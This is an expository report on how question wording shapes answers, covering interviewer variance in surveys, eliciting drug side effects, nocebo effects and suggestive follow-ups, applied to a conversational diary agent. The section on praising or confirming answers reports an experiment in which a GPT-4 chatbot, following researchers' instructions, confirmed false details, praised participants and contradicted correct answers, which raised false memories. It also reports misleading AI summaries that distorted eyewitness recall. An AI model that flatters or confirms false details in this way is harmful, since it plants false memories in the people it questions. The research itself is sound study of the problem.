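Testing whether conversational interviewing raises ρ requires many interviewers, random assignment and questions that people find hard. *Can conversational interviewing improve survey response quality without increasing interviewer effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports a face-to-face survey in Germany that had all three. *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups of Survey* (West, 2019) describes the design in detail.

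The researchers chose 15 large areas and randomly selected 480 people in each from a government database of employment histories. All 7,200 had jobs and had been unemployed at least once. The researchers trained two of the four interviewers in each area in standardized interviewing and the other two in conversational interviewing, and randomly assigned each interviewer 120 of the area's 480 names. From April to October 2014, the 60 interviewers conducted half-hour interviews about housing, work history and social networks. The researchers chose topics they expected to be difficult and worded many questions so that they could check the answers against the official records.

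The random assignment within areas matters because interviewers usually work close to home. If one interviewer covers a rich district and another a poor one, their respondents will report different incomes whatever the interviewers do, and the difference will look like an interviewer effect. In Germany, four interviewers shared each district, and both techniques were used in each. The team used simulations to estimate that it needed about 1,800 completed interviews, or 30 per interviewer, to detect realistic differences in variance between the two groups.

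Conversational interviewing improved accuracy, as it had in the earlier U.S. experiments. Interviewer variance rose significantly on only 5 of 55 items. One was the length of the interview. West's summary lists the other four as the number of rooms in the home, hours worked per week, the longest period of employment in the past 20 years, and the number of close friends outside the household. Each of these four answers depends on what the respondent counts, such as whether a large hallway is a room or unpaid overtime is work. Interviewers who explained these definitions differently, or only to some respondents, would have gotten different numbers.

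Counting significant items understates the overall change, although only five of the 55 were significant and a few would be by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold. In the German experiment, the average ρ was 0.018 for standardized interviews and 0.030 for conversational ones, according to West, Ong and colleagues' video paper. A comparison of 30 interviewers with 30 others can easily miss a modest increase on a single item. A few items with large increases may also account for most of the change. If the average covers the same 55 items, a rise of 0.13 on each of the five would produce the whole difference. The highest ρ in both groups was over 0.36, so most items must have been well below the average.

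At 30 interviews per interviewer, the average design effect would be 1.52 for the standardized group and 1.87 for the conversational group. A survey of 1,000 people would then be about as precise as 657 independent interviews with the standardized technique and 535 with the conversational one. In the German data, however, West reports that on items where the variance rose, the reduction in bias more than made up for it, so the mean squared error fell.

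A hypothetical example shows why this is likely. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes/no question and about half say yes. With the two average design effects, the variance is 3.8 squared percentage points for standardized interviewing and 4.7 for conversational interviewing, a difference of 0.9. If better explanations reduce the bias from five points to four, the squared bias falls from 25 to 16. That reduction of 9 is about ten times the increase in variance. As with the babysitters, standardized interviewing would do better if there were hardly any bias to remove. A larger survey with more interviewers favors conversational interviewing even more, because the variance shrinks while the bias stays the same.

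The evidence on mean squared error is probably stronger for some of these items than for others. Official records can confirm how long someone held a job, but employment records are unlikely to show how many rooms their home has or how many close friends they have, so any estimate of bias in those two answers would have to come from another source.

### Recruiting, measuring and uneven explanations

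Interviewers can get different results without influencing anyone's answers if they persuade different kinds of people to take part. Survey researchers call this nonresponse error variance and distinguish it from measurement error variance, which arises when interviewers get different answers from similar people. A second 2018 paper from the German project, *Nonresponse and Measurement Error Variance among Interviewers in Standardized and Conversational Interviewing*, separated the two.

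The official records covered everyone in the sample, including people who never gave an interview, so the researchers could compare interviewers at three stages: the true values for everyone on an interviewer's list, the true values for those who took part, and the answers those people gave. If interviewers already differ at the second stage, they recruited different people. If differences appear only at the third stage, the interviews themselves produced them.

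West's slides show that, in the conversational group, respondents' reported ages differed between interviewers mainly because some interviewers had recruited older people than others, not because they had measured age badly. The conversational technique is unlikely to have caused this, because interviewers recruit people before they explain any questions. For the longest period of employment, most of the difference between interviewers in the conversational group arose in the answers rather than in recruitment. Interviewers in the standardized group had recruited people with somewhat different employment histories, but their respondents' reports seemed to lie closer to the average, which hid the difference.

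The researchers chose these items partly because they had substantial interviewer variance, so the results don't represent the whole questionnaire. Measurement tended to be the larger source of variance in these items with both techniques, so standardized wording had not removed the interviewer's influence on the answers.

West suggests that uneven use of the technique may be one reason for the higher variance in conversational interviews, and recordings of the interviews fit that explanation. *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing* reports a detailed coding of 111 of the interviews. Conversational interviewers gave explanations to people who showed no sign of confusion, and they used neutral probes more often than the researchers had expected. An interviewer who says "whatever it means to you" to one respondent and gives a full definition to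 the next is switching between techniques. The neutral probes also made the conversational and standardized interviews more alike than their labels suggest, so the experiment may understate both the benefit of consistent explanation and the variance that fully improvised interviewing would add.

Needless explanations can also lengthen interviews without changing the answers, as Hubbard and colleagues found with interviewers who judged tone poorly. That may be why interview length was among the five items in Germany.

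### One model as the only interviewer

A company that uses one AI model with one set of instructions for all its interviews is in effect using a single interviewer with a very large workload. The survey experiments did not test this case, so what follows is inferred from their formulas. As m, the number of interviews per interviewer, grows, the effective sample size from one interviewer approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of variation in answers due to the interviewer. If ρ were 0.01, as it might be for a human interviewer, even a million interviews would give no more information than 100 interviews without an interviewer effect.

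Suppose half of a population would say yes to a question if nobody influenced them, and ρ is 0.01. As before, a typical interviewer's slant is then five percentage points in either direction. The table compares two surveys of 10,000 people, one by a team of interviewers and one by a single model whose slant is typical of the team's.

| Who asks | Typical error from sampling people | Typical error from interviewers' slants |
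|---|---|---|
| 200 interviewers, 50 interviews each | 0.5 points | 0.35 points |
| One model, 10,000 interviews | 0.5 points | 5 points |

The team's slants partly cancel, because some interviewers push answers up and others push them down. The model's slant doesn't cancel, so extra interviews with the same model make the company more confident in the wrong number. If the true figure is 50 percent and the model pushes answers up by five points, the survey will find about 55 percent, with a conventional 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 54 to 56, well above the true figure. A survey of only 100 people would probably have included the true figure, since its interval would have extended about ten points on each side.

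Interviewer effects that would add variance across a team become bias when one AI conducts every interview. The company's data would not reveal this bias, because an analyst estimates ρ by comparing interviewers and there is only one. The variance between interviewers is zero by construction, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the AI has eliminated interviewer effects.

A model can still be considered one interviewer even if it words its follow-ups differently in every conversation, because human interviewers also vary their wording. The slant comes from whatever stays the same. If a model usually offers examples when an answer is vague, and those examples usually favor one kind of answer, changing the words each time will not remove the slant. West, Ong and colleagues noted a similar risk with their video recordings, which presented a question identically every time and so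 could magnify differences between interviewers.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that probed open-ended answers and sorted them into categories during the interview. Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes whatever the question, slightly increased the number of categories the chatbots assigned wrongly. These errors probably point mostly in the same direction, so interviewing another 1,800 people in the same way would not have averaged them out.

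The size of the problem is unknown, because a value of ρ from human interviewers may not apply to AI models. Models may differ from each other less than people do. The choice of model would then matter less, but the answers could still be wrong, because all the models could share a bias. Human teams have this problem too. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues cite a study in which respondents overstated their university grades to interviewers. Researchers rarely measure shared bias because they need true values to do so, which the German team had for employment histories. Randomly assigning users to different models or prompts would reveal only how the biases of those models or prompts differ.

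A constant slant does less harm when the answers are used for comparison. If a model inflates reports of billing problems by five points in both March and April, the change between the months will still be correct. The comparison fails if the model changes or if the slant differs between groups, for instance because older users accept the model's suggestions more readily than younger ones. A medication diary might show a patient reporting more tiredness in April only because an updated model had started asking about it. If the agent stores the model version, its instructions and the exact follow-up question with each answer, a doctor or analyst can check whether the questioning changed when the answers did.

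## How do reports of side effects change with the way people are asked?

Drug trials have measured how much the symptoms people report can change with the way they are asked. Trial staff can usually find out about pain, nausea or low mood only by asking.

### A trial in which everyone took a placebo

*Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events* (Bent, Padula and Avins, 2006) compared three ways of asking 214 men about their health. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review that systematically surveys the research, gives the details. The men had enlarged prostates and had joined a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy. For the first month they all took a placebo without knowing it. At the end of that month, the researchers randomly assigned each man a form to fill in.

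One form asked, "Did you have any significant medical problem since the last study visit?" Another asked whether a medical problem had limited the man's usual activities for more than a day. The third listed 53 symptoms, grouped by part of the body, and asked which he had experienced.

| Form | Men | Men who reported anything | Events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant medical problem | 70 | 10 (14%) | 11 |
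| Any problem that limited activities for more than a day | 70 | 9 (13%) | 14 |
| Checklist of 53 symptoms | 74 | 57 (77%) | 238 |

Men reported about 20 times as many events per person on the checklist as in answer to the first question. More than five times as many men reported at least one event on the checklist, and those who did listed an average of 4.2, compared with 1.1 for the first question.

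Saw palmetto caused none of these events, because nobody had taken any. The 238 events could still be real, since many older men have a headache, a cold or a sore back in any given month, and these count as adverse events whatever caused them. The checklist may well have given a fuller picture of the men's health. But comparing answers to different questions can mislead. If researchers gave the checklist to people on a drug and the open question to people on a placebo, even a harmless drug would appear to cause a twentyfold increase in symptoms.

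The trial probably overstates how much difference naming symptoms makes. Both open questions set a threshold for what to report, but the checklist did not. A man who had two mild headaches could truthfully report no significant medical problem and also tick "headache" on the checklist. Part of the gap therefore comes from asking about different things, but the trial cannot show how much.

### More symptoms, including some serious ones

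Allen and colleagues found 33 studies that had compared ways of asking, the earliest from the 1960s. Most compared an open question with a checklist or a rating scale, and people nearly always reported more when the questions were more specific. The studies differed too much to combine into one estimate, but the reviewers calculated a risk ratio for some of them. This was the share of people who reported at least one event in answer to an open question, divided by the share who did so on a checklist. The ratios ranged from 0.12 to 0.64. At 0.12, 12 people would report an event in answer to an open question for every 100 who would report one on a checklist.

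The review's tables give the following results for five of the studies.

| Who answered | Reported an event when asked openly | Reported an event on a checklist | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men taking a placebo (Bent and colleagues) | 14% | 77% | 0.19 |
| People with Parkinson's disease | 42% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Employees of a research company | 41% | 89% | 0.46 |
| Migraine patients | 28% | 60% | 0.48 |
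| Students or staff outside any trial | 80% | 93% | 0.87 |

The gap can also be small, as the last row shows. The patients with Parkinson's disease and migraine answered both kinds of question, while the other studies compared separate groups.

The study of company employees also tested whether people would report more symptoms if they had more room to write. Of those given a blank form with three lines, 41 percent reported a symptom, compared with 36 percent of those given ten lines, which is not a reliable difference. People reported more when the form named symptoms, but not when it only gave them more space. An agent that replies "Tell me more" similarly invites a longer answer without naming symptoms, so it may not learn of those the user has forgotten or thinks too minor to mention.

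An open question would be a useful filter if people left out only trivial symptoms. Ten of the studies that questioned the same people in more than one way looked at how serious the events were, and in six of them, the events people raised in answer to an open question tended to be more severe or troublesome.

But a filter that works on average can still lose serious events. Greenhill and colleagues (2004) questioned the families of 59 children who had recently started psychiatric medicines. Clinicians asked three general questions, then 18 about known effects of the drugs, then 24 that covered the body system by system. Doctors took action on 31 percent of the events reported in answer to the general questions, but only 15 percent of those from the system-by-system questions. The general questions produced only 48 events, though, and the system-by-system questions added 129, including 19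 of the 37 events that clinicians judged relevant.

Other studies in the review had similar results. Of 415 migraine patients, 31 rated a side effect as severe on a checklist after not mentioning it when asked openly. In Rabkin and colleagues' (1992) study of psychiatric patients, 61 percent of the events rated severe or very severe came from the checklist. But the events that led doctors to suspend or stop a drug came from the open question, and all occurred in people taking a drug rather than a placebo.

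Checklists also miss side effects. Monteiro and colleagues (1987) studied people taking clomipramine, an antidepressant that can cause sexual problems. Of those who described such problems in an interview, 36 percent had not reported them on an earlier checklist that asked about sexual function. They were worried about the problems, and some were secretly cutting their dose because of them.

### Finding out what the drug did

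Researchers identify a drug's side effects by comparing people who took it with people who took a placebo. A checklist leads both groups to report more ordinary ailments, which can hide a difference between them, but an open question may produce too few reports to show one.

Suppose 200 people take a drug and 200 take a placebo. In both groups, 20 percent feel sick for ordinary reasons, and the drug makes another 10 percent of those who take it feel sick. If everyone who felt sick ticks the box on a checklist, the researchers count 60 people on the drug and 40 on the placebo. If the researchers ask an open question instead, perhaps only a tenth of the people with ordinary sickness and a fifth of those made sick by the drug mention it. The count is then eight people on the drug and four on the placebo. The open question gives a higher ratio, 2 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1, but the difference between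 eight and four could easily be due to chance, while the difference between 60 and 40 probably isn't.

Wernicke and colleagues (2005) found a similar pattern in three placebo-controlled trials with 653 participants. For 22 of 29 symptoms, the ratio of reports on the drug to reports on the placebo was higher with open questions than with checklists. But the checklists showed a statistically significant difference for nine symptoms, and the open questions for only five.

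Results from other trials differ on which method is better at detecting differences in side effects between drugs. When researchers compared the blood pressure drugs labetalol and propranolol, people on labetalol reported more side effects on a checklist, but not spontaneously. In a trial of two other blood pressure drugs, isradipine and amlodipine, only the open question showed a difference. Allen and colleagues drew no conclusion about which method is better.

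A medication diary covers only one user and has no placebo group. The closest substitute for that group is a record of how the user felt before starting the drug, so asking "Did you have headaches before?" may be more useful than asking five more questions about the headaches.

### What psychiatrists' notes leave out

Outside trials, doctors often ask about side effects only in general terms. In *Underrecognition of Clinically Significant Side Effects in Depressed Outpatients*, Zimmerman, Galione and colleagues (2010) compared the notes of six psychiatrists with a checklist of 31 side effects that 300 of their patients filled in straight after an appointment. Five of the six psychiatrists did not know what the study was testing.

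The patients reported 2,301 side effects, about 14 times as many as the 167 the psychiatrists had recorded. (The paper's abstract gives 20 times, which does not match its own counts.) Even counting only side effects they had often or every day, patients averaged 2.1 each, compared with 0.6 of any kind in the notes. Reduced sex drive was very or extremely troubling for 15 percent of patients, but psychiatrists had noted it, at any level, for 6 percent.

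Some of the items that patients ticked were probably not side effects. The checklist described every item as a common side effect of psychiatric medicines, but nervousness, tiredness and poor sleep are also symptoms of depression. The researchers had no record of how patients felt before treatment. Still, symptoms of depression cannot explain all the ticked items. The psychiatrists said afterward that they had written down every side effect their patients mentioned. If so, their notes accurately recorded conversations in which most of the side effects never came up. An agent that stores users' words exactly but never asks about anything they leave out would also produce accurate but incomplete records.

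### Why people leave things out

In *How experiences become data*, Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had not mentioned things earlier. The study, one of 33 in the Cochrane review, took place within two trials of a malaria drug. The South African trial gave the drug to volunteers who had HIV but were otherwise healthy, and who stayed on a hospital ward for several days. The Tanzanian trial treated outpatients with malaria symptoms, most of whom also had HIV.

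Staff asked 18 people in South Africa and 80 in Tanzania a general question about their health and medicines, then went through a checklist with them. Researchers later interviewed 27 of those who had reported something more when asked the checklist questions, for one to two hours each.

| What people reported | General question | Added on the checklist | Added in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
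| South Africa: past illnesses | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| South Africa: adverse events | 23 | 20 | 1 |
| South Africa: medicines | 17 | 23 | 4 |
| Tanzania: past illnesses | 285 | 245 | 15 |
| Tanzania: adverse events | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Tanzania: medicines | 196 | 2 | 9 |

Trial staff rated every additional adverse event as mild and unlikely to be due to the drug. The checklist hardly changed the number of adverse events recorded in Tanzania, perhaps because people there were recovering from malaria and mostly wanted to talk about feeling better.

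People often said they had forgotten an ailment, especially if it was minor or already over. Others remembered but did not think it counted. "No, I was not sick at all," said one South African. "Just only coughing, flu, only that." One participant did not mention being blind in one eye until staff asked specifically. Some did not count tuberculosis as being badly sick if they had not gone into hospital for it. A checklist helps with all of these because it reminds people and shows them that even minor problems are worth reporting.

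Participants also judged for themselves what caused their symptoms. On the South African ward, someone who felt unwell might ask whether anyone else had the same symptom and, if nobody did, decide that the drug had not caused it. Researchers normally determine the cause later by comparing many people's reports, which they cannot do if people have already left out the unusual symptoms. Asking "Have you had any side effects?" encourages the same mistake, because people have to decide what caused a symptom before they report it. Asking "Have you felt different in any way?" lets them report the symptom without judging its cause.

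Some Tanzanian patients named their main problem and assumed that the doctor would ask about anything else that mattered. If a user does the same, an agent could easily misread their silence as a sign that nothing else is wrong.

Fear is harder to deal with. South African participants described others who had hidden an illness, or hidden that they hadn't taken their HIV drugs, because they were afraid of being sent home from the trial. In Tanzania, clinics had told HIV patients not to use traditional medicines. One man imagined a doctor asking what he had taken the day before, when it was a neem root remedy. "I must lie because already that is wrong," he said. A direct question would make this man's record worse, because his denial would replace a gap with a false statement that looks like a fact. An agent might do better to explain first why it needs to know and who will see the answer,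 though the study did not test this.

### Does asking create symptoms?

A checklist might also cause symptoms through the nocebo effect, in which people develop a symptom because they expect one. In *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients*, Howick, Webster and colleagues (2018) distinguish this from misattribution, in which someone has an ordinary headache and blames the pill. Both differ from better recall, in which someone had a headache, forgot about it, and remembered it because it was on the checklist.

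Timing helps to tell these apart. The men in the saw palmetto trial answered questions about the previous month. If they had not seen the list before, it could not have caused headaches they had three weeks earlier. At most, it could have made them notice a slight ache as they read, or count something they would normally have ignored. A nocebo effect is more plausible the following month, after they have read the 53 symptoms and know what to look for. An agent that asks about nausea every evening also reminds its user to look for it.

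Most of the evidence concerns warnings rather than questions. Howick and colleagues describe a trial of aspirin and another drug for angina in which only some hospitals' consent forms mentioned stomach problems. At those hospitals, six times as many people dropped out because of minor stomach symptoms as at the others. Doctors found ulcers and bleeding about equally often in both groups, so the warning seems to have affected how people felt, or what they put up with, but not physical damage. The forms were not assigned to hospitals at random, so the patients may have differed in other ways.

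*Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which men with enlarged prostates were more likely to report reduced semen volume if they had been told about sexual side effects. In another experiment in the review, stronger warnings about acupuncture did not significantly increase reports of harm.

Some writers suspect that just asking about a symptom can have the same effect as warning people that a drug causes it. *Putting the 'Art' Into the 'Art of Medicine'* cites a 2012 review that lists "Are you feeling nauseous?" among phrases that could draw unwanted attention to a symptom. This suspicion is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. In one chemotherapy study in the 2026 review, asking patients which side effects they expected did not significantly increase the side effects they had overall.

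The large number of symptoms in placebo groups is not good evidence either, because many of these people would have felt unwell anyway. Howick and colleagues combined reviews covering 1,271 trials, and in the median review 49 percent of people on a placebo reported an adverse event. To estimate how many would have done so without a placebo, they looked at results in 15 trials that also had an untreated group. The reported rate was 6.51 percent with a placebo and 4.25 percent without treatment, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

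Even that difference appears to depend on an arithmetic error. The researchers divided 40 people with events by 614 people on a placebo, but the placebo groups in their table add up to 751, because they left out one trial's 137. With everyone included, the placebo rate is 5.3 percent, and chance could easily produce the gap. Fourteen of the 15 trials also came from a review of acupuncture, and sham acupuncture, unlike a sugar pill, can make the skin sore.

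People can report symptoms before a drug has had time to act. In the experiment *Minimizing Drug Adverse Events by Informing About the Nocebo Effect*, 31 of 44 people reported at least one of 20 symptoms two minutes after taking a supposed medicine. More than half reported a headache. Those who had more symptoms beforehand also reported more afterward, which suggests some were describing how they already felt.

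People who had read about the nocebo effect reported fewer symptoms than people who had read a standard leaflet, but only for symptoms that the leaflet did not list. If people had reported symptoms because the leaflet listed them, reading about the nocebo effect should have reduced reports of those symptoms most. Perhaps it made people more cautious about what they counted as a symptom. Everyone answered the same questions, so the experiment cannot show whether the questions affected what people reported.

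In their Cochrane review, Allen and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether specific questions lead people to report events that did not happen, because none of the 33 studies had an independent record of what people had actually felt. In the study that came closest, 78 people with diabetes wrote down their symptoms every day for three months and also completed a checklist covering either the last four weeks or all three months. The checklist detected only a third of the adverse drug events in the diaries. Between 10 and 51 percent of what people reported on the checklist matched their diaries, depending on how the researchers did the matching. The unmatched reports could be false, or people could have left real symptoms out of their diaries. This study is encouraging for a diary agent because a simple open question, asked every day, brought up many events that a detailed list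 missed later.

### Asking openly first and specifically second

General and specific questions each miss some side effects, so Allen and colleagues suggest in their review that trials could use both. Howick and colleagues also recommend combining them, but this is not yet standard practice. In *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of malaria researchers, 12 of 39 trials used both, 10 used only specific questions and 7 used only general ones.

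An agent has to ask the open question first, because once it has gone through a list, it can no longer find out what the user would have said without it. If it starts with the open question, it gets an answer in the user's own words and can still go through a list afterward. The open question may affect the answers to the list by getting people to think about their health, but it does not suggest any particular symptom.

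The list of side effects to ask about can be short if the agent knows which drug the user takes. Clinicians in the South African and Tanzanian trials suggested asking in detail about a well-studied drug's known risks and relying on a general question for everything else. They worried that longer lists would produce many minor complaints, but also that short ones would miss a mild problem that makes people stop taking the drug. Even a short list should include embarrassing effects, such as sexual problems. According to the Cochrane review, international guidance tells trial staff to ask about these specifically.

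If the agent stores each question with its answer, a reader can also tell which symptoms the user volunteered and which the agent named. Staff in the South African and Tanzanian trials entered checklist answers in separate fields for the same reason. An invented record for the user who wrote that the new pills made them feel "off" might look like this:

| What the agent asked | What the user said | How it came up |
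|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "the new pills make me feel off" | Volunteered |
| "Have you noticed anything else since you started them?" | "Not sleeping great" | Open question |
| "Have you had any headaches, nausea or dizziness?" | "Headaches, yes. Not the others" | Agent named it |
| "Did you get headaches before you started the pills?" | "Most weeks" | Follow-up about the past |

A doctor who sees only "headaches" might blame the pills. The full record shows that the user mentioned headaches only when the agent named them, and that they had headaches before starting the pills. It also shows that the user said they had not been dizzy, but that nobody asked about a rash, so the doctor can't tell from the record whether they had one.

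An analyst can also count volunteered complaints separately. Changing the agent's list of symptoms should affect this count less than the total, but it can still have an effect, because a user who has been asked about dizziness for a month may start to mention it without being asked.

### When the person who reported it has gone

Trial staff see their participants regularly, but drug companies also receive reports from patients and doctors they have never met. These reports often come by phone or letter, and many are incomplete. European law requires companies to have a system for collecting, recording and analyzing reports of adverse events with their products. French rules also require a company to ask a second time if the person who made a report doesn't answer its first request for more information.

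*Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* (Benaïche, 2025) describes how this works at Bayer in France. Staff file the original report in a safety database. A case evaluator in the company's global team reads it and proposes questions. A local safety officer decides which ones to send, adds any that are missing and writes to the reporter. The database keeps all the case documents and a record of each attempt to contact the reporter, so a later reader can check the company's interpretation against what the reporter originally wrote.

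Someone still has to classify reports that stay unclear. In Sharma's glucose example, the coder used a vaguer term rather than add a fact that nobody had supplied. An agent can likewise keep the user's sentence, store its own classification in a separate field, and choose the broader term when the sentence doesn't support a narrower one.

Bayer tested whether MyGenAssist, its internal version of ChatGPT, could help safety officers write the letters faster. Three officers wrote them as usual for two months, then used MyGenAssist to produce first drafts for the next two. The model filled in a standard template and translated the evaluator's questions from English into French, and an officer checked every draft. The average time per case fell from 22.3 minutes to 17.0. After adjusting for differences between the cases and the officers, Benaïche, who works for Bayer, estimated that MyGenAssist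 reduced the time by 23.3 percent. However, one of the three officers was new to the job and may have become faster with practice anyway.

Benaïche concludes that the tool saved time without changing the response rate, but the study was too small to show that the rate was unchanged. Reporters answered 20 of 48 letters written without the tool (42 percent) and 27 of 74 written with it (36 percent), which is consistent with anything from a drop of about 23 percentage points to a rise of about 13. The study also did not assess how reliable the drafts were or whether the replies filled the gaps in the reports. A poor translation could change the question, so even a clear reply might not provide the missing information.

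There was no reply in 75 of the 122 cases after up to two attempts, regardless of who drafted the letters. A company that writes to people after they have reported a problem will often not learn what they meant. An agent that takes the report itself has a better chance of finding out, because it can ask "What do you mean by 'off'?" while the user is still in the conversation.

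## Which follow-up questions bias the answer?

A follow-up question can bring out a missing detail, but it can also suggest one to the user. Suppose the diary agent keeps questioning the user whose new pills make them feel "off". Each invented question in the middle column pushes the user toward an answer, and the wording beside it asks for the same information with less pressure.

| How the question pushes | Suggestive wording | Better wording |
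|---|---|---|
| Presupposes a fact | "When did the dizziness start?" | "When did you start feeling off?" |
| Praises or confirms an answer | "Good catch! Headaches are common with these." | "Thanks, I've noted that." |
| Offers one candidate answer | "Is it more of a sick feeling?" | "What does 'off' feel like?" |
| Invites a yes | "You're still taking them every day, right?" | "On how many of the past seven days did you take them?" |
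| Repeats until the answer changes | "Are you sure you haven't had any headaches?" | "On Monday you wrote that your head hurt. Was that a headache or something else?" |

Researchers have tested most of these kinds of pressure, though rarely one at a time.

### Presupposing a fact

An agent that asks "When did the dizziness start?" assumes the user has been dizzy. A user who replies "Tuesday" has accepted that assumption, although the agent never asked whether it was true. To object, the user would have to notice the assumption and reject it before answering.

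Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested the effect of such questions on witnesses. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store and randomly assigned 50 to each of four groups. Three groups then answered 25 yes/no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One of the five asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

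One group answered these questions on a written form, and another answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot. A third group answered them in a chat with a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on their answers. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned toward yes on one of the five false details.

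| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of responses, so 36.4 percent means people accepted 1.8 of the five false details on average. The written form's rate was double the control group's, which shows that questions presupposing false details can lead people to accept them even without a conversation. The scripted chatbot's rate did not differ reliably from the form's.

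The control group's rate also nearly doubled in a week, although nobody had asked these participants a misleading question. Chan and colleagues suggest that the participants had confused the video with their own imagination. The first memory test may also have contributed, because everyone had to answer questions about the false details, including whether one of the robbers had a tattoo. If so, even a neutral yes/no question about a detail can make people more likely to "remember" it later. "How did the robbers arrive?" avoids that risk because it doesn't mention a car.

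### Praising or confirming an answer

The GPT-4 chatbot had instructions to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answers fitted the evidence. When one participant said yes to the question about the camera, it replied that the answer was correct, added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle, and called the participant's attention to detail "commendable". It also had instructions to push back when people rejected a false detail. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one.

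These comments account for the difference of about ten percentage points between the two chatbots on the same day. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that came from praise, because the chatbot that made the comments also confirmed false details, invented new ones and contradicted people who were right. It also presented itself as a police chatbot, which may have given its comments more authority. Simple praise such as "good answer" might have a much smaller effect.

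Chan and colleagues chose the misleading questions and told the model to reinforce them, so their result does not show how often a chatbot would mislead people without such instructions. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might refuse those instructions or follow them more convincingly. The experiment is better evidence about people, who can come to remember a false detail after a chatbot confirms it. An agent could have the same effect by accident if it misread a message and then praised the user for agreeing with the misreading.

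No one seems to have published a direct replication of the experiment. The same team ran a related one with 180 people, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025). Participants saw an article and then received no further information, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them more.

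Summaries can have a similar effect. In September 2026, Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno published a study of people who watched a short animated clip of a car hitting a pedestrian. The researchers first asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of two such clips, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Misleading summaries reduced the accuracy of people's memories from 84 to 45 percent, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). Nobody asked these people leading questions. An agent that repeats its understanding of a report and asks "Is that right?" is also giving the user a summary, and any mistake in it may change what the user remembers.

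The broader finding that misleading information after an event can alter people's memory of it is much older than chatbots. *The misinformation effect*, by Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, describes the effect as robust, though researchers still disagree about how it works.

Questions from a chatbot can also help memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third answered a fixed series of questions from a chatbot, a third answered similar questions in person, and a third answered none. The questions followed British police guidance and included open invitations to describe what had happened.

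A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in depth. People who had talked to the chatbot recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those who had answered questions in person and 38.2 for those who had answered none. The chatbot group's accounts were also somewhat more accurate than those of the group with no early questions (89 percent versus 85 percent). Dando and Adam write that both groups questioned early invented fewer details than the third group, but the averages in their table show the opposite. The gain in correct details is much clearer. An agent that asks about an event soon afterward may therefore help the user remember it later, if its questions don't contain the answers.

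### Offering one candidate answer

Interviewers often suggest an answer when they try to make a reply fit a form. Ongena and Dijkstra (2010), in *Preventing mismatch answers in standardized survey interviews*, found that the most common problem in a telephone survey was replies that did not match the required format, and that interviewers tended to respond to these with suggestive probes.

Smit, Dijkstra and van der Zouwen (1997), in *Suggestive Interviewer Behaviour in Surveys*, give an example. An interviewer asked how satisfied a respondent was with their income, and the respondent said it wasn't easy but they weren't complaining. The interviewer should then have read out five options, from "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied", but offered only "dissatisfied" and "very dissatisfied". The respondent chose "dissatisfied", and the interviewer asked whether that was because they were having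 a hard time making ends meet. The respondent then talked about trying to make ends meet on a pension.

The respondent's first reply probably belonged near the middle of the scale, but the interviewer had left the middle out. In the next question, the interviewer supplied a reason for an answer that the respondent might not have chosen from the full list. The interviewer could have avoided both problems by reading out all five options, then asking "Why are you dissatisfied?" if that was the answer. In earlier recordings, the researchers had found suggestive wording in nearly a quarter of 317 exchanges that involved probing, usually a yes/no question that contained one possible answer.

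To measure the effect, interviewers asked 235 people aged 55 and over in a small Dutch town whether they had had to adapt to getting older. After the first reply, the interviewers offered a restricted choice of answers. One group offered three options around the reply. Another offered only "often" or only "not often", depending on whether the reply leaned toward yes or no. A third offered the single option that seemed closest to the reply.

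| What the interviewer offered | Very often | Often | Now and then | Not often | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 12% | 19% | 46% | 6% | 17% |
| "Often" or "not often" | 9% | 33% | 19% | 25% | 15% |
| The closest option | 4% | 20% | 37% | 17% | 23% |

People tended to accept what the interviewer offered. When interviewers offered only "often" or "not often", 58 percent of people gave one of those two answers, compared with 25 percent of people offered three options. Even the three-option version was not quite neutral, because it always included "now and then", the most popular answer.

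The averages don't show this. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 5, both groups average about 3.0, because the suggestions moved people away from the middle in both directions. But the correlation between people's age and their answers about adapting to old age rose from almost nothing (0.03) with three options to a moderate level (0.35) with "often" or "not often". Nobody knows which result is closer to the truth, because the researchers had no independent measure of how much people had adapted.

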